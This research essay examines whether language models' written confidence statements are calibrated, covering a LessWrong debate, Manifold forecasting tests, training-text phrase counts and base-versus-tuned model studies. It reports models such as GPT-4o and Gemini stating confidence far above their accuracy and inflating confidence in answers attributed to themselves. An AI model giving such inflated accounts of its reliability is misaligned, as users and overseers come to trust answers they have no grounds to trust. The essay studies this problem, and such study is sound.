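A discussion on the forum LessWrong was about the difference between predicting an event and predicting a number that someone writes about it. It began with *Are language models good at making predictions?*, a test by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2023). The test took 5,000 questions from Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the probability that each would resolve as true. GPT-4 was overconfident. Events it put at 20% happened about 35–40% of the time, and those it put at 80% happened about 60–75% of the time.

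A commenter, Tao Lin, replied that tuned models are poorly calibrated, whereas base models are sometimes perfectly calibrated. dynomight asked whether this is because log loss calibrates single tokens, which makes percentage predictions calibrated too, until later training on human ratings destroys the effect. dynomight found this explanation "quite intuitive".

Another commenter, Sune, disagreed. Sune wrote that calibration would be intuitive if one gave the model the start of a story, sampled many continuations and counted how many ended with the event. If 30 of 100 continuations of a story about a tennis final ended with the younger player winning, the estimate would be 30%. But a model asked for a percentage writes the number itself as a token. For that number to be calibrated, the forecasts in the training text would presumably have to be calibrated, which Sune thought very unlikely.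 dynomight was "100% convinced" by this argument.

Sune's distinction can be restated as a difference in what caused the author to write the token. A match report names the winner because that player won, so a model that predicts match reports well must predict matches. A forecaster writes "30%" before the match, based on a belief, and the later result can't change that number. Log loss therefore trains the model to predict the result when the next token is the winner's name, but to predict the forecaster's belief when the next token is a stated probability.

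Sune said that even the story method works only if the prompt's details are representative and there is no bias towards certain endings. Underdogs may win tennis matches more often in novels than in reality, so a model that continued the prompt as fiction could be calibrated about stories but still give the wrong probabilities for real matches.

Sune and another commenter, justinpombrio, both assumed that GPT-4's written numbers were well calibrated before tuning. justinpombrio asked why they would be if the model mimics badly calibrated humans. Two others replied with links to a plot in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report describes the model before tuning as "highly calibrated", meaning that its "predicted confidence in an answer" generally matches the probability of being correct.

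But the plot measures answer probability, not written percentages. According to its caption, the horizontal axis shows the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The vertical axis shows how often each letter was correct. The theory of log loss can explain why answer probability is calibrated. Pages with multiple-choice questions presumably tend to print the correct letter after "Answer:", so how often a letter appears there is close to how often it is right. A second plot shows that this calibration is much worse after tuning.

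So the plot doesn't show that GPT-4 ever wrote calibrated percentages, and we don't need to explain how it could have learned them from badly calibrated people. The plot is also a poor comparison for dynomight's test, which used written numbers from a tuned model. We can't tell from that test whether the overconfidence came from the training text or from tuning. Another commenter suggested using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to the Manifold questions, which would have matched the plot more closely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured both token probabilities and written percentages in base models, and found that the probabilities of answer letters were much better calibrated.

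### Manners and round numbers

People choose confidence phrases for many reasons besides how likely they think something is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews linguistic research on how people communicate uncertainty. Speakers use strong wording to persuade and weak wording to be polite, and they hedge more with people of higher status, such as a manager or teacher. They also hedge when a mistake could have serious consequences, because being wrong harms them more if they spoke firmly.

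In the mixture formula, these motives belong to p(c | author, q, a). An employee and a manager who are equally sure of a sales figure may word their confidence differently, and a model that predicts both correctly will have learned workplace norms for wording as well as facts about sales. A change in the apparent audience could therefore change a base model's stated confidence without changing its answer or accuracy. This prediction follows from the theory, but the linguistic studies don't test it on models.

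Numbers are less exact than they look because people round them. Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers often say 50 when they mean 47, and that listeners treat multiples of 5 as approximate. A number such as 52 suggests that the speaker has measured something, and needless precision can sound pedantic. People also choose round numbers to signal that they don't know the exact value.

Models show a similar pattern. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models' written confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, and mostly in multiples of 5.

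In the LessWrong discussion, justinpombrio correctly argued that if people rounded to the nearest 10%, a model that followed the convention would face a cap on how well calibrated it could be, but the cap is quite high. Suppose an author has perfectly calibrated beliefs, spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and rounds them to the nearest 10%. Everything between 65% and 75% becomes "70%", and those claims are true 70% of the time on average. Only the two end values are miscalibrated, because claims labeled "100%" are true 97.5% of the time and those labeled "0%" are true 2.5% of the time. The calibration error is 0.0025, and rounding adds about 0.0008 to the Brier score.

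Rounding does more harm when most beliefs lie near an end of the scale. A 1-in-25 chance of error and a 1-in-1,000 chance both become "100%", so a reader deciding which answers to check can't tell them apart. The narrow range that Xiong and colleagues found is probably a bigger problem than rounding. If a model is right 60% of the time but nearly always writes 80% or higher, its calibration error will be about 0.2 or more, however finely it divides that range.

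Some researchers treat such findings as evidence that models imitate people. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports results suggesting that stated confidence mimics language in the training set and does not truly reflect uncertainty about the answer, and it cites Xiong and colleagues as support. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the same work more cautiously, calling imitation only a potential cause of the overconfidence.

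The cautious reading seems better. Multiples of 5 are hard to explain without human convention, since nothing about the questions would favour 85% over 84%. High confidence is weaker evidence of imitation, because tuning could also produce it. And a model that follows people's habits in its choice of numbers could still move between 80% and 95% in response to some estimate of its own, so imitation doesn't establish why it gives one number rather than another.

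### When models and authors differ in ability

Even if the people who wrote the training text were perfectly calibrated, a model that copied their confidence could be miscalibrated, because it is good at different things. Lin and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. They therefore expected a model to need further training before it could state calibrated probabilities.

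People who express certainty about simple arithmetic, such as "2 × 3 × 7 = 42", are nearly always right. But GPT-3's median accuracy on the addition and subtraction tasks in Lin and colleagues' training set was 21%. If it expressed the confidence people usually have in simple arithmetic, it would claim near-certainty on these tasks and be wrong about four times in five. On the security quiz it would be underconfident, because it would reproduce the hesitation of people who were less accurate than it was.

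The arithmetic case depends on imperfect prediction. A perfect text predictor would get sums right as often as the people who wrote the text, but GPT-3 had learned how people write about arithmetic better than it had learned arithmetic. This is probably common, since pages of sums look much alike even though their answers differ.

How we choose a perfect predictor's answers can also create a mismatch. Suppose the rates for the 100 authors also hold among the authors who answer each question. On every question 60% give the right answer, so it is always the most probable one. If the software always selects the most probable answer but still samples the confidence number, the model is right every time, yet it writes "90%" in 85% of cases and "60%" in 15%, which averages 85.5%. With the same text and the same probabilities, changing the rule for picking an answer has turned a model that was overconfident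 by 24 points into one that is underconfident by 14.5.

### When calibration would carry over

Calibrated next-token probabilities would yield calibrated confidence statements if the people who wrote the training text were calibrated and the model reproduced both their answers and their stated confidence. Of the answers these people marked "80%", 80% would be right, and likewise for every other number. A model that sampled answers and numbers together from exactly this distribution would then also be calibrated, by definition.

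Statements of "90%" can be correct on average even if individual authors are miscalibrated. This happens if half the authors who write "90%" are right 80% of the time and the other half are always right. But the balance is fragile. If a prompt resembled the first half's writing, the model would be right 80% of the time when it said "90%".

A model trained on text by calibrated authors can still be miscalibrated if its ability doesn't match theirs. Suppose 50 authors write "80%" and 40 of them are right, while another 50 write "40%" and 20 of them are right. These authors are perfectly calibrated, and 60% of them are right overall. Now take a model that is also right 60% of the time and writes "80%" and "40%" equally often, but can't tell which answers the authors would have doubted. Its answers will be right 60% of the time whichever number it writes, so its calibration error will be 0.2.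 The model has to be unsure about the same answers as the authors, not just unsure equally often.

The confidence that authors express in training text may partly match the model's accuracy. Few people know obscure facts, and these facts also appear rarely in training text, so people and models should get many of the same questions wrong. Authors' hesitation would then indicate where the model is likely to be wrong. Verbalized confidence could therefore help discriminate between right and wrong answers even if the numbers were too high, but it would fail to do so on tasks like arithmetic, which people find easy and GPT-3 did poorly on.

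A more promising condition is a context that selects text in which someone has fitted the stated confidence to results. Lin and colleagues put 50 examples in GPT-3's prompt, and its confidence statements became almost as well calibrated as after further training on about 10,000 examples. The confidence stated in the examples reflected how often GPT-3 answered each type of sum correctly. One can infer that the examples shift the mixture's weight to an author whose confidence follows GPT-3's success rate, which removes both the mismatch in ability and the authors' overconfidence. Even if that inference is wrong, the result shows that a model can write calibrated numbers without changes to its parameters.

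It matters that the numbers in the context fit the results. Describing a well-calibrated person may not have the same effect. dynomight's prompt told GPT-4 that it was an "expert superforecaster", a term for people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and GPT-4 was still overconfident. Much of the text that presents its author as an expert is written by people who are not experts. But GPT-4 had been tuned, so its overconfidence is only weak evidence of how a base model would respond.

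Even if a model becomes calibrated in one of these ways, its stated confidence might not reflect its own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues observe that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Its confidence numbers would be useful on questions like those the person could judge. On new kinds of questions, where the model's strengths differ from the person's, the numbers could become wrong with no visible change in how the model writes.

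## How training text teaches models to talk about confidence

If log loss teaches a model to state confidence the way authors do, its statements can only be as well calibrated as theirs. One could test the authors' calibration directly by collecting statements such as "I'm 90% sure" from training text and grading the answers that come with them. Researchers studying training text have mostly counted phrases instead. Better evidence on accuracy comes from psychology, where experimenters ask people how well they did on a test and then mark it.

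### How well people judge themselves

People overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), an influential account of these experiments, Don Moore and Paul Healy attribute this to imperfect information: people who don't know exactly how they did shift their estimate towards what they would expect on an average test. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this account and compares language models with it.

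Suppose someone expects to get 6 out of 10 on a test and gives that expectation the same weight as an accurate impression of how they did. After getting 2 right they would estimate 4, and after getting 10 right they would estimate 8. They know even less about other people's results, so their estimates of those results stay even closer to 6. As a result, people tend to think they did better than others on easy tests and worse on hard ones.

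If authors resemble these test-takers, their text expresses too much confidence on hard subjects and too little on easy ones, so it is too simple to say that people are overconfident. Their confidence would still rise with accuracy, so a model that copied them should give somewhat higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, even where its calibration is poor. But the resemblance may be loose, because test-takers have to answer every question, while people online mostly choose what to answer. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Belarus is will usually not post a guess.

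Words for confidence also add noise because people mean different things by them. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Readers also take "possible" to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more serious, such as deafness rather than equally common insomnia. Each person uses such words fairly consistently, but a model learns from text written by many people.

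People's estimates of their own accuracy fall on hard tests, though not far enough. At least one tuned model does not reproduce this pattern. Xu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 questions from each of two open-ended test sets and asked it to state its confidence in each answer. Its accuracy fell from 74% on the easier set to 31% on the harder one, but its average stated confidence rose from 77% to 87%.

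When the researchers instead showed GPT-4o the questions and asked only how many it could answer, it estimated 75% and 25%, compared with actual scores of 74% and 36%. The model could evidently tell the hard questions from the easy ones, yet this hardly affected the confidence it stated with each answer. It may have been imitating what people write after committing to an answer, but tuning could have the same effect.

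### Confidence phrases in web text

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, searched the Pile, a public collection of text that developers have used to train language models. In the text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, people asking questions seemed to sound more certain than people answering them. The seven certainty phrases the researchers counted appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while the five hedges appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers.

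The counts for individual phrases make half of this finding look weaker:

| Phrases, per million words | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 245 | 69 |
| The other six certainty phrases | 34 | 35 |
| "I think" | 162 | 303 |
| The other four hedges | 60 | 134 |

Expressions of certainty are more common in questions than in answers almost entirely because of "I know", which people asking for help probably use to list what they already understand. When that phrase is excluded, expressions of certainty are equally common in both, and "it must be" is more common in answers. The difference in hedging is more robust, since it remains when "I think" is excluded.

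Zhou and colleagues also read samples to see how people used the phrases. People asking questions often used "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In answers, "I think" was often a polite way to correct someone, and a person who writes "I think you meant to write" may have no doubt. These examples support the premise that people use confidence words for purposes besides reporting confidence. But nobody graded the answers, so the counts don't show whether a Stack Exchange answer with "I think" is less likely to be right than one without it.

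Percentages are often not literal statements of confidence either. After removing computer code, the researchers sampled 100 uses of "100%". Only three expressed complete certainty, while 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Many of the others did not concern confidence. A model trained on such text is therefore exposed to "100%" more often in expressions of uncertainty than in sincere claims of certainty.

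Some percentages are also far more common than others. In a million samples from the Pile, Zhou and colleagues found large spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%, and smaller ones at other multiples of 5 and 10. They suggest that phrases such as "100% organic" and "95% confidence interval" contribute to these spikes. Ulmer and colleagues found that the frequencies vary by type of text. The number 100 is especially frequent in newspapers, and 50 is more frequent in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

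Models have similar habits. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68% of its replies, but only 79% of those answers were right. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers.

When the researchers then changed the scale to run from 3 to 38, between 58% and 68% of each model's ratings were still multiples of 5, although only 7 of the 36 whole numbers in that range are. In the worst case, 21% of a model's ratings fell well outside the scale. Simply converting an internal estimate to the requested scale would not explain either result.

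It is harder to explain why models favour particular round numbers. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares models' confidence ratings with the percentages in RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The models wrote 95% most often, but it is rare in RACE. Based on phrases such as "X% sure" on Reddit, the paper concludes that models probably copy the way people exaggerate in conversation.

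The spike at 95% in the Pile is another possible explanation, but if the spike comes from confidence intervals, models would have to transfer the number from statistics to statements about trivia. Ulmer and colleagues tested more generally whether models copy expressions of confidence from training text. They ranked phrases and percentages by how often they appear in various collections of text and in the replies of six commercial models, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.33 and 0.53 for phrases and 0.06 and 0.47 for percentages. These results are weak evidence of copying, because any fluent writer uses common phrases often, and the researchers could not confirm that the models had trained on these texts.

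Habit doesn't fully explain which numbers the models choose. In Dai and Wang's tests, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88, far above the 0.5 expected if the models chose arbitrarily among the numbers they use most. The models seem to have learned from people which numbers to write, but something related to correctness seems to influence which of those they choose for a given answer.

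### Putting the phrase before the answer

Zhou and colleagues also tested how confidence phrases affect a model's answers. They added one of 50 phrases to a trivia question, producing prompts such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and let the model continue. They mainly used the largest GPT-3, a base model, with 653 questions from four sets.

GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after hedges and 40% of the time after expressions of certainty. On TriviaQA, its accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Its accuracy was 63% without an added phrase, and only one of the 50 phrases, "Online says it's", raised it, to 66%. So hedges usually lowered accuracy on TriviaQA too, but by less than expressions of certainty did.

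Much of the difference came from verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. Accuracy was 35% with these verbs and 47% with others. On questions about capital cities, "We realize it's" lowered accuracy to 14%, while several other phrases left it at 100%. Few people would answer a quiz question with "We realize it's", so the odd wording may have contributed to the errors. The researchers found no correlation between a phrase's predictability and the accuracy of the answers, but a common phrase can still fit badly after a trivia question. The effect was also smaller in GPT-4, a stronger model, which scored 82% after hedges and 79% after expressions of certainty.

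In a second experiment, the phrases contained percentages from 0% to 100%. After "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 was right on 57% of the TriviaQA questions. The calibration error across phrases and question sets was high, between 0.30 and 0.50, but the researchers attached every percentage to the same questions. A model that ignored the phrase and got 57% right every time would have an error of 0.32 over the seven percentages they used, because 57% is far from 0%, 10% and 100%.

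People normally write "I'm 90% sure" about questions they think they can answer, so in ordinary text the phrase is evidence of how easy the question is for its author. This design removed that link, which the premise is about, because the experimenters chose the phrase. The results show that GPT-3 did not respond to confidence phrases as a sensible person would, but they are much weaker evidence about what such a phrase indicates when a model writes it.

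An appendix to the same paper reports a more direct test of this. The prompt contained 50 example questions with answers, and each example answer included a hedge if GPT-3 gave the correct answer a probability below 0.5. On new questions, GPT-3 was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it didn't. In another version, the example answers expressed certainty when the probability was above 0.5, and GPT-3 was right about 79% of the time whether or not it expressed certainty.

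In both versions, the phrases tracked GPT-3's token probabilities more reliably than they tracked correctness. The probabilities were more spread out when the model hedged and more concentrated when it claimed certainty. So there was already some evidence in 2023 that a base model given suitable examples could express a little of its own uncertainty in words.

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested how added phrases affect confidence in newer models. They compared the probabilities a model gave to complete statements, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and the same sentence with "Iran", and treated the most probable statement's share of the total as the model's confidence. Adding "possibly" fairly consistently made models less overconfident. Adding percentages, as in "I'm 0% confident that", had smaller and more erratic effects, perhaps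 because such sentences are rarer in training text.

In two tuned Gemma 3 models, "certainly" also reduced overconfidence, although the word should increase it. This experiment, too, measures how a phrase that someone else chose affects models.

### Tracing a stated number to training documents

A different approach is to look for the documents that taught a model to write a given number. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) do this with a method called TracVC in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They applied it mainly to tuned versions of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The models answered 4,817 questions in all, drawn from five sets, and after each answer gave the probability that it was correct.

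For each reply, a search engine retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the number the model gave. The first ten might be about an escape from Alcatraz, while the second ten could be about any subject but contain words like "probability" and "confidence".

The researchers then estimated how much each document influenced the reply. The gradient of the loss on a text describes how small changes to the model's parameters would raise or lower that loss. If the gradients for a document and a reply point in similar directions, a training step on the document should also make the reply more likely. TracVC measures this similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

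With ten documents in each group, there are 100 ways to pair a content document with a confidence document. TracVC counts which one has the higher score in each pair, adds up the counts over all questions and computes

ratio = pairs won by the content document ÷ pairs won by the confidence document.

A ratio above 1 means that text about the subject usually had more influence, and below 1 that generic text about confidence did. The models split:

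| Model | Ratio, all training data | Pairs won by content | Ratio, pretraining text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.12 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.11 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may imitate the language of certainty without grounding it in the subject, and they suggest that larger models might be more sensitive to surface patterns. The second idea is a guess, because the study included only one model of that size. The split is also modest, especially for pretraining text, where content came out ahead in about 53% of pairs for both of the smaller models.

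The measure has bigger problems. A search by shared words misses relevant documents that use different words and finds irrelevant ones that contain "confidence". Individual influence scores are noisy, as the researchers acknowledge, and different ways of summarizing them give conflicting results. For OLMo2-13B, content documents had the higher average score even though they scored lower in most of the pairs.

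A more worrying result is that the ratios barely moved when the researchers left the stated number out of the calculation, going from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. Xia and colleagues count this in the method's favour, because the result doesn't depend on which number the model wrote. But a measure of what led a model to write "0.9" ought to change when "0.9" is removed. The ratio may mostly describe which documents resemble the question, the answer and the request.

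Even a reliable ratio would need careful interpretation. A document about Alcatraz could help a model recognize that its answer is right, or it could make the model overconfident just by making the topic familiar.

### Personas and audiences

If a model's stated confidence depends on the kind of author it imitates, changing the author should change the confidence even when the answers stay the same. Xu and colleagues tested this on three tuned models, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70B. They told the models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and to estimate how many of ten questions that person would get right. The estimates were higher for experts and lower for laymen, while accuracy stayed about the same. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts.

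The prompts differ slightly from that description. To measure accuracy, the researchers told the model "You are" an expert or a layman. To measure confidence, they described a third person, "A", and asked how many questions A could answer. It is reasonable to expect an expert to outscore a layman. The estimates count as errors only because the researchers compared them with the model's own score, which hardly depends on the role it plays. So this result doesn't show that a persona changes a model's confidence in its own answers.

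A second experiment comes closer, because the prompts for both accuracy and confidence said "You are" and gave a race, gender and age group. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores in every role, and their accuracy changed little. Their estimates were lower for women than for men, and lower for the youngest and oldest groups than for people between 25 and 54. GPT-4o showed hardly any differences. The findings on race are unclear, because the paper's introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than others, but its conclusion lists it as underconfident.

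Ulmer and colleagues varied both the speaker and the audience when they asked six commercial models 250 TriviaQA questions. The scenes included an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect facing an interrogator and a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models either didn't state their confidence or stated it only in words or only in numbers. In strict hierarchies, they almost always stated it, often in both words and numbers.

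Calibration also varied widely between scenes, even though the questions were identical. One would expect this if models had learned the social rules for hedging along with the words. But a scene can also change the answers, so the variation in calibration could come from changes in confidence, accuracy, or both.

Other instructions have almost no effect. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), which also reported the clustering on multiples of 5, Xiong and colleagues found that prompts beginning "You are a confident GPT" and "You are a cautious GPT" produced nearly the same spread of stated confidence. When Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, its confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as it did without the instruction.

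These mixed results are hard to trace back to training text because the models were tuned. A model may lower its confidence as a "layman" because tuning rewarded convincing role-play. Tuning also gives a model a default way of speaking that a single adjective may not change, which could explain why "cautious" had so little effect. A cleaner test would be to give base models the same question and answer on pages that seem to be by different authors, and compare the probabilities of each confidence statement.

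## Likelihood-based and verbalized confidence compared in base models

On exam questions, the percentages that base models write as their confidence differ greatly in calibration from the probabilities they assign to answers. Base models are trained only to minimize log loss, so if next-token calibration carried over to confidence statements, the two should be about equally well calibrated.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base and tuned versions of six models: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B parameters), Qwen3 (4B and 30B), and Gemma 3 (4B and 27B). They used MMLU, where each question has four options, and first measured the probability of each option's letter. Then they presented each option separately as the proposed answer and measured the model's confidence in it by P(True), by a percentage from 0 to 100, and by a choice among seven phrases. They prompted the tuned models both with the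 same plain text as the base models and in the chat format, where markers separate user and assistant turns. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Measure | Base models, range | Base, mean | Tuned, plain text, mean | Tuned, chat format, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | 0.04–0.10 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.02–0.19 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Written percentage | 0.17–0.52 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
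| Written phrase | 0.27–0.41 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In every base model, both written measures were worse calibrated than both probability-based measures. Larger models were not reliably better. The larger Llama's percentages had half the error of the smaller Llama's, but the larger Gemma's percentages were worse than the smaller Gemma's.

### Three wrong answers in every four

Because the model rates all four options, only a quarter of the answers it rates are right. A model that always wrote "90%" would have an ECE of 0.65, and one that always wrote "50%" would have an ECE of 0.25. So some of the error in the table may come from a tendency to agree with whatever answer the prompt contains, which would matter less if the model rated only answers it had chosen. This tendency can be strong. In the chat format, tuned models' ratings of a question's four options, which should add up to 100%,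 added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the measure.

But P(True) covers the same options, three quarters of which are wrong, and its mean error in base models was only 0.10. So the design alone can't explain why the written percentages did so much worse.

Unlike ECE, the Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right options from wrong ones. If a quarter of the options are right, a model that always gives 25% has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. P(True) in the smaller Gemma base model had an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.188, so it was well calibrated but hardly distinguished right options from wrong ones. In the larger Llama, P(True) had an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.10, so it was both calibrated and informative.

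In five of the six base models, the written percentages were little more useful than a constant. Their Brier scores were within 0.03 of what a single fixed number with the same ECE would have scored. For example, a model that wrote "60%" beside every option would have an ECE of 0.35 and a Brier score of 0.31, and the smaller Llama base model scored 0.35 and 0.32. These models did not necessarily give nearly the same number each time, since useful and useless variation could cancel out. The larger Llama was the exception, with a Brier score of 0.14 where a constant would have scored 0.22.

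The way the researchers obtained the percentages may have contributed. They scored each of the 101 possible numbers instead of letting the models write freely. A number's score was its log-probability minus its log-probability in a neutral prompt without the question, and they took the number with the highest score. The subtraction offsets a model's general preference for some numbers, but it selects the number whose probability the question raised by the largest factor, which may not be the one the model would have written. Taking only the top number also ignores how the model spread its probability over the other 100. A probability-weighted average of all the numbers might be better calibrated.

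### Rating only the chosen answer

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, avoided the problem of the wrong options. They put the model's highest-likelihood answer in a new prompt as the "selected answer" and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was correct. They tested base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and two easier question sets, one on school science and one on common sense.

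Verbalized confidence was still less well calibrated than the likelihoods in all nine combinations of base model and question set, with an average ECE of 0.31 compared with 0.05. The gap was smallest for Mistral on school science, where the ECE was 0.11 for verbalized confidence and 0.08 for the likelihoods.

More surprisingly, the base model's average stated confidence was below its accuracy in eight of the nine cases. Llama answered 82% of the science questions correctly, but its stated confidence averaged 49%. The corresponding figures were 64% and 48% on MMLU, and 71% and 47% on the common-sense questions. Llama's calibration errors almost exactly equal these gaps between accuracy and average confidence, so its stated confidence was too low at nearly every level.

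A model whose ratings stay near the middle of the scale would look overconfident when most of the answers it rates are wrong and underconfident when most are right. This could reconcile the two studies, at least for the smaller Llama, which both tested, though with different prompts and ways of extracting the number. It would also explain why they disagree about tuning. Tuned models give higher numbers, which made the percentages worse in all six models in the four-option design. When Proskurina and colleagues had models rate only their chosen answers, tuning lowered the error of the written numbers in six of nine cases.

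These results fit the claim that calibration need not carry over, but they don't fit the simple explanation that base models copy overconfident people, since such models should write "90%" rather than "50%". Perhaps people rarely write a bare probability after a selected exam answer, so the prompt resembles some other kind of document, such as a probability exercise. Or the models may just be bad at following the rating instructions. Forcing a choice among numbers guarantees a readable reply, but the model may not be using the number as a rating.

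Unreadable replies also affect older results. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested Llama and Mistral models on MMLU questions without showing the options. They recorded 0.5 when they couldn't find a probability in the reply, so some of the moderate confidence in their data reflects only a failure to follow the format. They found that written confidence and confidence from a true-or-false question were both poorly calibrated, and no better in more accurate models, but they pooled base and tuned models in this comparison.

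### An answer presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on whether the answer appears to come from the model or the user. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked for confidence. They tested only tuned models, because base models have no chat format.

Confidence in an answer was higher when it was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's. On MMLU the average increase was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for written percentages and 27 for phrases, and it appeared in all six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed increases of 8, 11 and 22 points. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the mean ECE of written percentages from 0.61 to 0.43, and that of phrases from 0.50 to 0.24. The researchers call the higher confidence in the assistant's turn an "ownership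 bias" and recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right.

Three of the four options in each MMLU question are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence will usually improve calibration, and the MMLU figures may exaggerate the benefit. But the researchers found the same pattern when they gave a single answer without options, on school mathematics, common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU. The two prompts also differ slightly in wording ("your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other), so the experiment can't separate the effect of that word from the effect of the turn.

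The model had not necessarily chosen the answers in its own turn. On MMLU, the researchers put all four options there, including ones it would rarely have given. The bias is therefore a response to how the text attributes the answer. This is expected if confidence follows a simulated author, because a person who gives an answer has more reason to believe it than someone else judging it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that the model trusts its own process for generating answers. To help decide between these explanations, a base model could be given a quiz transcript in which either the contestant who answered or another contestant states a confidence. If the attribution alone raised that confidence, tuning would not be needed to explain the effect.

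### P(True) and the examples it needed

P(True) did well in these base models without worked examples, but it needed them when Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022. In their tests of Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, the option probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters, and calibration improved with model size and with five examples in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because the models chose that option too rarely.

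They then asked the model whether a given answer was true. For answers from existing multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It was worse at judging its own answers to trivia, arithmetic, missing-word, mathematics and programming problems. Without examples, P(True), the probability it assigned to "True", was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, though it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, so the model could already rank its answers, and the examples mostly corrected the probabilities it assigned to them.

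A model has trouble catching its own mistakes because it produced them after assigning them relatively high probability. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size judged answers from smaller models more easily than answers from larger ones. P(True) worked better when the model was also shown five sampled answers for comparison, especially on short answers. These samples give P(True) some of the information that semantic confidence uses.

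P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is true, may be better calibrated than a written percentage. Pages that ask whether an answer is true often go on to give the correct verdict, whereas people usually write percentages before they know the outcome. However, base models presumably see few pages that ask this question.

The same team also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, called P(IK) for "I know". The team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, graded them, and trained the model jointly with an added output that gave P(IK) directly. On new trivia questions, the largest model was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. When it had to guess missing words in stories, its AUROC was only 0.61 and its predictions were uniformly low. In early experiments, the team had also trained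 a model to write its confidence in steps of 10%, from "0%" to "100%". They had hoped that examples in the prompt would then help it on new kinds of task, but they saw no major gains and dropped the written version.

### Where written numbers do as well or better

Verbalized confidence is not always worse than likelihood-based confidence in base models. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gave models short descriptions of people in a US census survey, including details such as age and occupation, and asked about facts the descriptions left out, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Since people with the same description can have different incomes, even a perfect model would often have to give middling probabilities.

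The study compared eight base models with their tuned versions on five such tasks. To measure option probabilities, it offered "below" and "above" as lettered choices and averaged the results over both orders. To get written numbers, it asked for a probability, started the reply with "0.", and took the most likely next digit twice, so every reply was a readable number.

Averaged over the 40 combinations of base model and task, the ECE was about 0.19 for both the option probabilities and the written numbers. The written numbers had the lower error in 19 cases and the option probabilities in 20, with one tie. The best result came from the base version of Llama 3 70B, on predicting whether someone had a job. Its option probabilities had an ECE of 0.25, but its written numbers had an ECE of 0.05. The written numbers also had a Brier score of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.86, the same as a logistic regression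 fitted to data on 2.9 million people. So a base model can write well-calibrated and informative probabilities without examples in the prompt.

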